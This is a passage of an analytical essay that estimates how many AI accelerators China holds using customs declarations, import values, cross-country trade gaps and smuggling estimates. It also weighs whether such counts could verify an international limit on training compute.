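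The equation leaves out chips that Chinese companies use abroad. In the May 2026 essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, Cassia King estimates that companies worldwide bought chips equal to about 20 million H100s from 2022 to 2025, of which about 9 million were available to rent. King thinks rented American computing could add more than 60% to China's own. These arrangements can change quickly. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia after the US announced its November rule on remote access, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

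### Adding up the declarations

With access to the internal database, an analyst can estimate declared imports directly:

declared accelerators = sum over all declarations of (units declared × accelerators per unit)

The customs form often doesn't give the number of accelerators in each unit, so an analyst would have to look up many of the server models in a table.

Searching by price would catch many of the shipments that a search by name misses. The analyst could pull every computer, board or part with a declared price above, say, 500,000 yuan. That would find servers whose model names don't show which chips are inside, and even a board of eight H200s declared as an "adapter", unless the importer had also lied about the price.

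Checking the declarations looks manageable. Suppose importers declared a million accelerators in eight-chip servers, with an average of 25 servers per consignment. That makes 125,000 servers and 5,000 declarations. At ten minutes per declaration, one person could check them all in about five months, and a small team could do it in a few weeks. Boards declared by weight would take longer, as would goods that have two records because they passed through bonded zones.

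Mistakes about individual servers wouldn't change the total much. If the analyst assumed eight accelerators in every server and 5% of them had only four, the total would be about 2.5% too high. Mistakes about the chip model would distort the estimate of total computing power much more. The price would also help the analyst identify the model, since a server with eight H200s costs roughly twice as much as one with eight H20s.

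### Dividing import value by price

Outsiders have only the published totals, so they have to work backwards from money:

accelerators = import value × share spent on AI servers × accelerators per server ÷ price per server

Chinese customs recorded $21.9 billion of imports in 2025 under the tariff line that probably covers most servers. Nobody outside customs knows what share of that was spent on AI servers or which chips they contained. The table gives estimates for two possible shares and two kinds of server, at assumed prices of $130,000 for a server with eight H20s and $400,000 for one with eight Blackwell B200s. The figures in brackets are H100-equivalents, counting an H20 as about 0.15 and a B200 as about 2.5.

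| Share spent on AI servers | If all contained H20s | If all contained B200s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 400,000 chips (60,000) | 130,000 chips (330,000) |
| 70% | 940,000 chips (140,000) | 310,000 chips (770,000) |

Estimates of the number of chips differ by a factor of seven, and estimates of computing power by a factor of nearly 13. The case with the most chips, 940,000 H20s, has less than half the computing power of the case with the fewest. Someone who knew only the import value therefore couldn't tell whether a higher chip count meant more computing power or less.

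The true mix lies between these cases, because Nvidia sold billions of dollars of H20s early in 2025 and smugglers were bringing in B200s by mid-year. Even so, the method can do little more than rule out extreme claims.

Accelerators are harder to count in customs records when they share a code with cheap goods. The likely code for a bare accelerator covers processors and controllers of all kinds, including the chips in washing machines. World imports under that code came to $304 billion in 2023, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026). Average prices are little help, as China's chip exports show. They came to $177 billion in the first half of 2026, at an average of about a dollar per chip, according to James (2026), in *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*. Adding a million chips at $12,000 each would raise that average by about seven cents.

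Analysts also disagree about which code to use. OEC uses 8471.80, the code for "other units" of computers, to measure servers, and counts $35 billion of world imports under it. Complete servers more likely belong under 8471.50. An analyst who picked the wrong code would be measuring a different product, even if every later step were correct.

Routing servers through Hong Kong also distorts the declared price. If a dealer there buys a server at list price and sells it to a Shenzhen company for 50% more, the mainland importer declares the higher price. Dividing the declared value by the list price then overcounts the servers by 50%.

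### Checking the total against other countries' records

Every legal import should also be recorded as an export elsewhere, so researchers compare the two records. The figures rarely match exactly, partly because import values usually include freight and insurance and export values don't. A very large gap can mean that goods took an indirect route or that someone described them falsely.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports shipping to China. It attributes the gap mainly to China recording the trade by where the goods were made, while Taiwan records it by where they were sent.

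If a Taiwanese factory sells a $300,000 server to a company in Malaysia, which resells it to Shenzhen through Hong Kong, the customs authorities could each follow their own rules and still record different trades.

| Statistics of | What the server looks like |
| --- | --- |
| Taiwan | Export to Malaysia |
| Malaysia | Import from Taiwan, then perhaps an export to Hong Kong |
| Hong Kong | Import, then a re-export to the mainland |
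| Mainland China | Import of Taiwanese origin |

The server therefore adds $300,000 to China's imports from Taiwan and nothing to Taiwan's exports to China. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, since ordinary servers follow similar routes and fall under the same customs code.

Nanos and colleagues think many of the machines are AI servers because of their price. Trade with Malaysia and Indonesia works out at $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far too much for ordinary servers. They put the value at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If all of it was eight-chip servers bound for China, that would be 200,000 to 250,000 accelerators. (The article refers to a "type of chip that costs 400k a unit", but the unit must be a server. Anyone who took it for a single chip would get an answer eight times too low.)

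A second comparison covers Malaysia alone. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $300,000 to $400,000 per server, the $3.2 billion gap would be 64,000 to 85,000 accelerators, or 14% to 18% of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers sent to China in those years.

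These comparisons are the best public evidence on whether smuggled chips get declared in China. The $3.8 billion is in China's statistics only because importers declared it, and they must have declared substantial prices. If the gap consists largely of chips that left Malaysia in breach of US rules, Chinese customs has a record of them, though perhaps only as expensive servers.

There are also innocent explanations, such as Malaysia recording Hong Kong or Singapore as the destination of ordinary servers. It's also unclear why servers built in Taiwan would be in the Malaysian figure if China goes by where goods were made. Either factories assembled these servers in Malaysia or some importers entered the wrong origin. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia grew from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Two months of exports at the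 later rate would exceed the gap. But Malaysia was building its own data centres, so most of those machines could have stayed there.

Server prices in 2026 suggest that importers didn't all start hiding their chips after customs blocked the H200. Nanos and colleagues found that the average server price in China's import figures rose sharply that year. If importers had stopped declaring AI servers, or had declared them as cheap goods, the average should have fallen. Importers may have found it enough to leave the accelerator's name off the form and otherwise declare the server truthfully.

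Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. If diverted servers explain much of the gap, the gap should shrink in the months after the halt.

Chinese customs could already answer much of this question, because its forms list the country of origin and the country of dispatch separately. A search for servers made in Taiwan, dispatched from Malaysia and priced above $200,000 would take minutes. The result would also be a good list of suspected violations of US export law, which gives Beijing a strong reason not to publish it.

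Analysts could also check customs records against Nvidia's accounts, but only for some chips. Sales of a model made only for China are a much better guide than total revenue from the country. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, or about 1.5 million at $12,000 each. If an analyst found only 1.2 million H20s in the declarations, the missing 300,000 might be in servers with vague descriptions, on boards declared by weight, or still in a Taiwanese factory. This check doesn't work for H100s and B200s, because Nvidia's sales figures don't show which chips sold elsewhere ended up in China.

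### How much the declarations might miss

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had the equivalent of about 1.9 million H100s at the end of 2025. Known smuggling allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI puts at about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. That would make the legal and domestic total about 1.2 million. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling adds 660,000.

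Other estimates are similar, though they measure different things. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), including chips Chinese companies use remotely. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a newer estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, that about 10% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to China; 10% of King's 20 million is 2 million.

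*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that that newer estimate relies on companies packaging nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so the chips first appear in Taiwanese trade records. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

Nanos and colleagues give a much higher figure for restricted chips, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of them have ended up in China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole data centres, it would support about 1.1 million H100s, or 750,000 B200s with the computing power of 1.9 million H100s. If it covers only the chips, these numbers double. Chips that arrived in 2026 could explain some of the difference from Epoch AI's 660,000, but probably not all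 of it.

The trade data suggest that an analyst could recognise a substantial share of the smuggled chips in customs declarations, but nobody has measured that share. The table therefore assumes that between a quarter and three-quarters of the smuggled chips are unrecognisable, because importers either hid them or described them so falsely that an analyst couldn't identify them. It also assumes that 400,000 of the 1.2 million legal and domestic H100-equivalents were made in China, and that importers declared the rest properly.

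| H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smuggled in the American sense | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| Share unrecognisable to customs | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Unrecognisable imports | 73,000 | 330,000 | 1.2 million |
| Domestic production | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Total stock | 1.5 million | 1.9 million | 2.8 million |
| Share of stock outside customs records | 32% | 39% | 57% |

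Beijing could find out the domestically made part of the stock by asking a fairly small number of Chinese chipmakers. The unrecognisable imports would then be 5% of the stock in the low case, 18% in the middle case and 43% in the high case.

An official with only the government's own numbers would have trouble telling the low case from the high case. Recognisable imports and domestic production add up to 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the low case and 1.6 million in the high case, while the true totals are 1.5 million and 2.8 million. A count of about 1.5 million could therefore be nearly complete or miss almost half the country's computing power.

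Earlier estimates were similarly uncertain. The think tank CNAS (2025), which estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, calculated that these chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a median of 10%. In its charts, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China's data are opaque.

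### Finding the chips after they enter

Even a perfect record of imports would go out of date as companies resold, moved and rented out the chips. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported on documents showing that Moonshot AI had agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip the US doesn't allow in China. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). The servers belong to a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026).

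If the documents are accurate, the chips passed through at least three companies, only one of which was an AI company. Even if the liquor seller's subsidiary had imported the servers and declared them accurately, customs records would have listed a drinks business as the user of about 256 of the most advanced chips in China. To trace the chips to Moonshot, officials would need both the sales contract and the rental contract.

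The documents were Chinese financing filings, so some record of these chips existed inside China. Lenders want to know what equipment secures a loan and who is paying to use it, so a government could learn a lot from such filings. But they would cover only chips that somebody had borrowed against or leased.

Nvidia had trouble finding its own chips even with a customer's cooperation. When it checked Megaspeed in late 2025, it couldn't locate about 50,000 of them, and two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told US officials they didn't have Megaspeed's servers, according to Grunewald. Nvidia later said visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of the chips. Officials in Beijing would have more legal power than Nvidia, but they would be looking for many more chips, held by many more companies.

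Electricity records could help Beijing find the largest sites. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, 10,000 H100s need about 14 megawatts, which a grid company would notice. But Moonshot's 32 servers would need only around 0.7 megawatts, which is easy to miss in a large building. Outsiders can also study the largest sites without customs data. For example, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

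A more direct approach is to use the chips themselves to help verify their location. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses such methods for enforcing US export controls. Beijing would presumably object to any version that reported to Nvidia or the US government, since it summoned Nvidia in 2025 partly because it feared such reporting.

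### What other agencies know

No public source describes customs giving another ministry a list of AI chip imports. There are only signs that the agencies exchange some information, such as an unsourced report that customs coordinated its 2025 port checks with the Cyberspace Administration, and customs' clearance of the approved H200s. Tax officials also need to match a company's value-added tax deductions with what it paid at the border, but they could do that with the company's name and the amount, so they may never see the chip model.

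Exchanges like these would help officials decide what to do about a particular company or shipment. For a national count, they would need to combine all the declarations with figures from Chinese chipmakers and, ideally, invoices for later sales. The agencies answer to the same leadership, so if it ordered them to pool the data, they could probably do so within months.

The industry ministry's reported behaviour is weak evidence that nobody had compiled a good inventory of the chips by the autumn of 2026. Before deciding on the RTX Pro 5500, the ministry reportedly asked companies how many they wanted and what for. It would have had to ask this in any case, because customs records don't show future demand. But officials who already had a good inventory might also have asked about the gaps in it, and no report mentions that.

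### Whether the count would be good enough

The best argument for using declarations as a baseline is that researchers already get plausible national totals from the public data, and declarations contain far more. Importers very probably declared most of the A800s, H800s and H20s, and the trade figures suggest that they declared many of the restricted servers as well. Each declaration also names a company that officials can call. If declarations account for 80% of the imported chips, investigators can concentrate on the other 20%.

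The opposing argument is that the chips missing from the records are likely to be the powerful ones. Importers had no need to hide H20s in 2024 but may well have had reason to hide B200s. A hundred thousand missing B200s would have more computing power than all the H20s China imported before April 2025. Grunewald cites a report by The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is six times the roughly 40,000 H200s that Grunewald estimates have entered under the new licences. Even if Beijing knew exactly where those 40,000 went, it could still know little about the country's most advanced hardware.

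The baseline argument seems stronger for a total up to the end of 2025, mainly because expensive servers appear in China's own import statistics. It is weaker for 2026, when importers had more reason to disguise what they were bringing in. Whether the records are good enough also depends on what Beijing wants the total for. An estimate with an error of 20% would be enough to plan electricity supply or decide how many H200s to admit.

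An international limit on AI computing could require much more. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above a certain size. The number of chips needed to break the limit secretly is the size of the run divided by the number of operations each chip can contribute. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a developer achieves 40% of that for 100 days, each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. The table compares the number of chips needed with a national stock of 1.9 million H100-equivalents.

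| Largest training run allowed | H100s needed to reach it | Share of national stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 operations | 2,900 | 0.15% |
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 1.5% |
| 10^27 operations | 290,000 | 15% |

Chip counts alone could rule out a secret run at the limit only if they missed fewer chips than the middle column shows. The middle estimate of unrecognisable imports, 330,000 H100-equivalents, is more than 11 times that number for a limit of 10^26 and slightly above it for 10^27. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) similarly equates the more than 450,000 chips that smugglers may have sent to China in 2024 and 2025 with one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026.

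This test is stricter than a treaty would need, because missing chips are dangerous in this sense only if someone can connect them. Three hundred thousand chips scattered among hundreds of small companies would be hard to use together to train one model. A treaty could therefore tolerate a fairly large error in the national count if inspectors were confident of finding every large cluster. To find those clusters, they would rely more on electricity use and site visits than on import forms.

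A cap on the country's total computing power would be harder to check this way, because scattered chips count towards it too. If the cap were 2.5 million H100-equivalents, China would be well under it in the low and middle cases and over it in the high case. The official count would be between 1.4 million and 1.6 million in all three cases. Another government would want to see how Beijing had estimated the missing chips, and might ask for the customs declarations. These would show which companies had been buying restricted servers, and through which countries.
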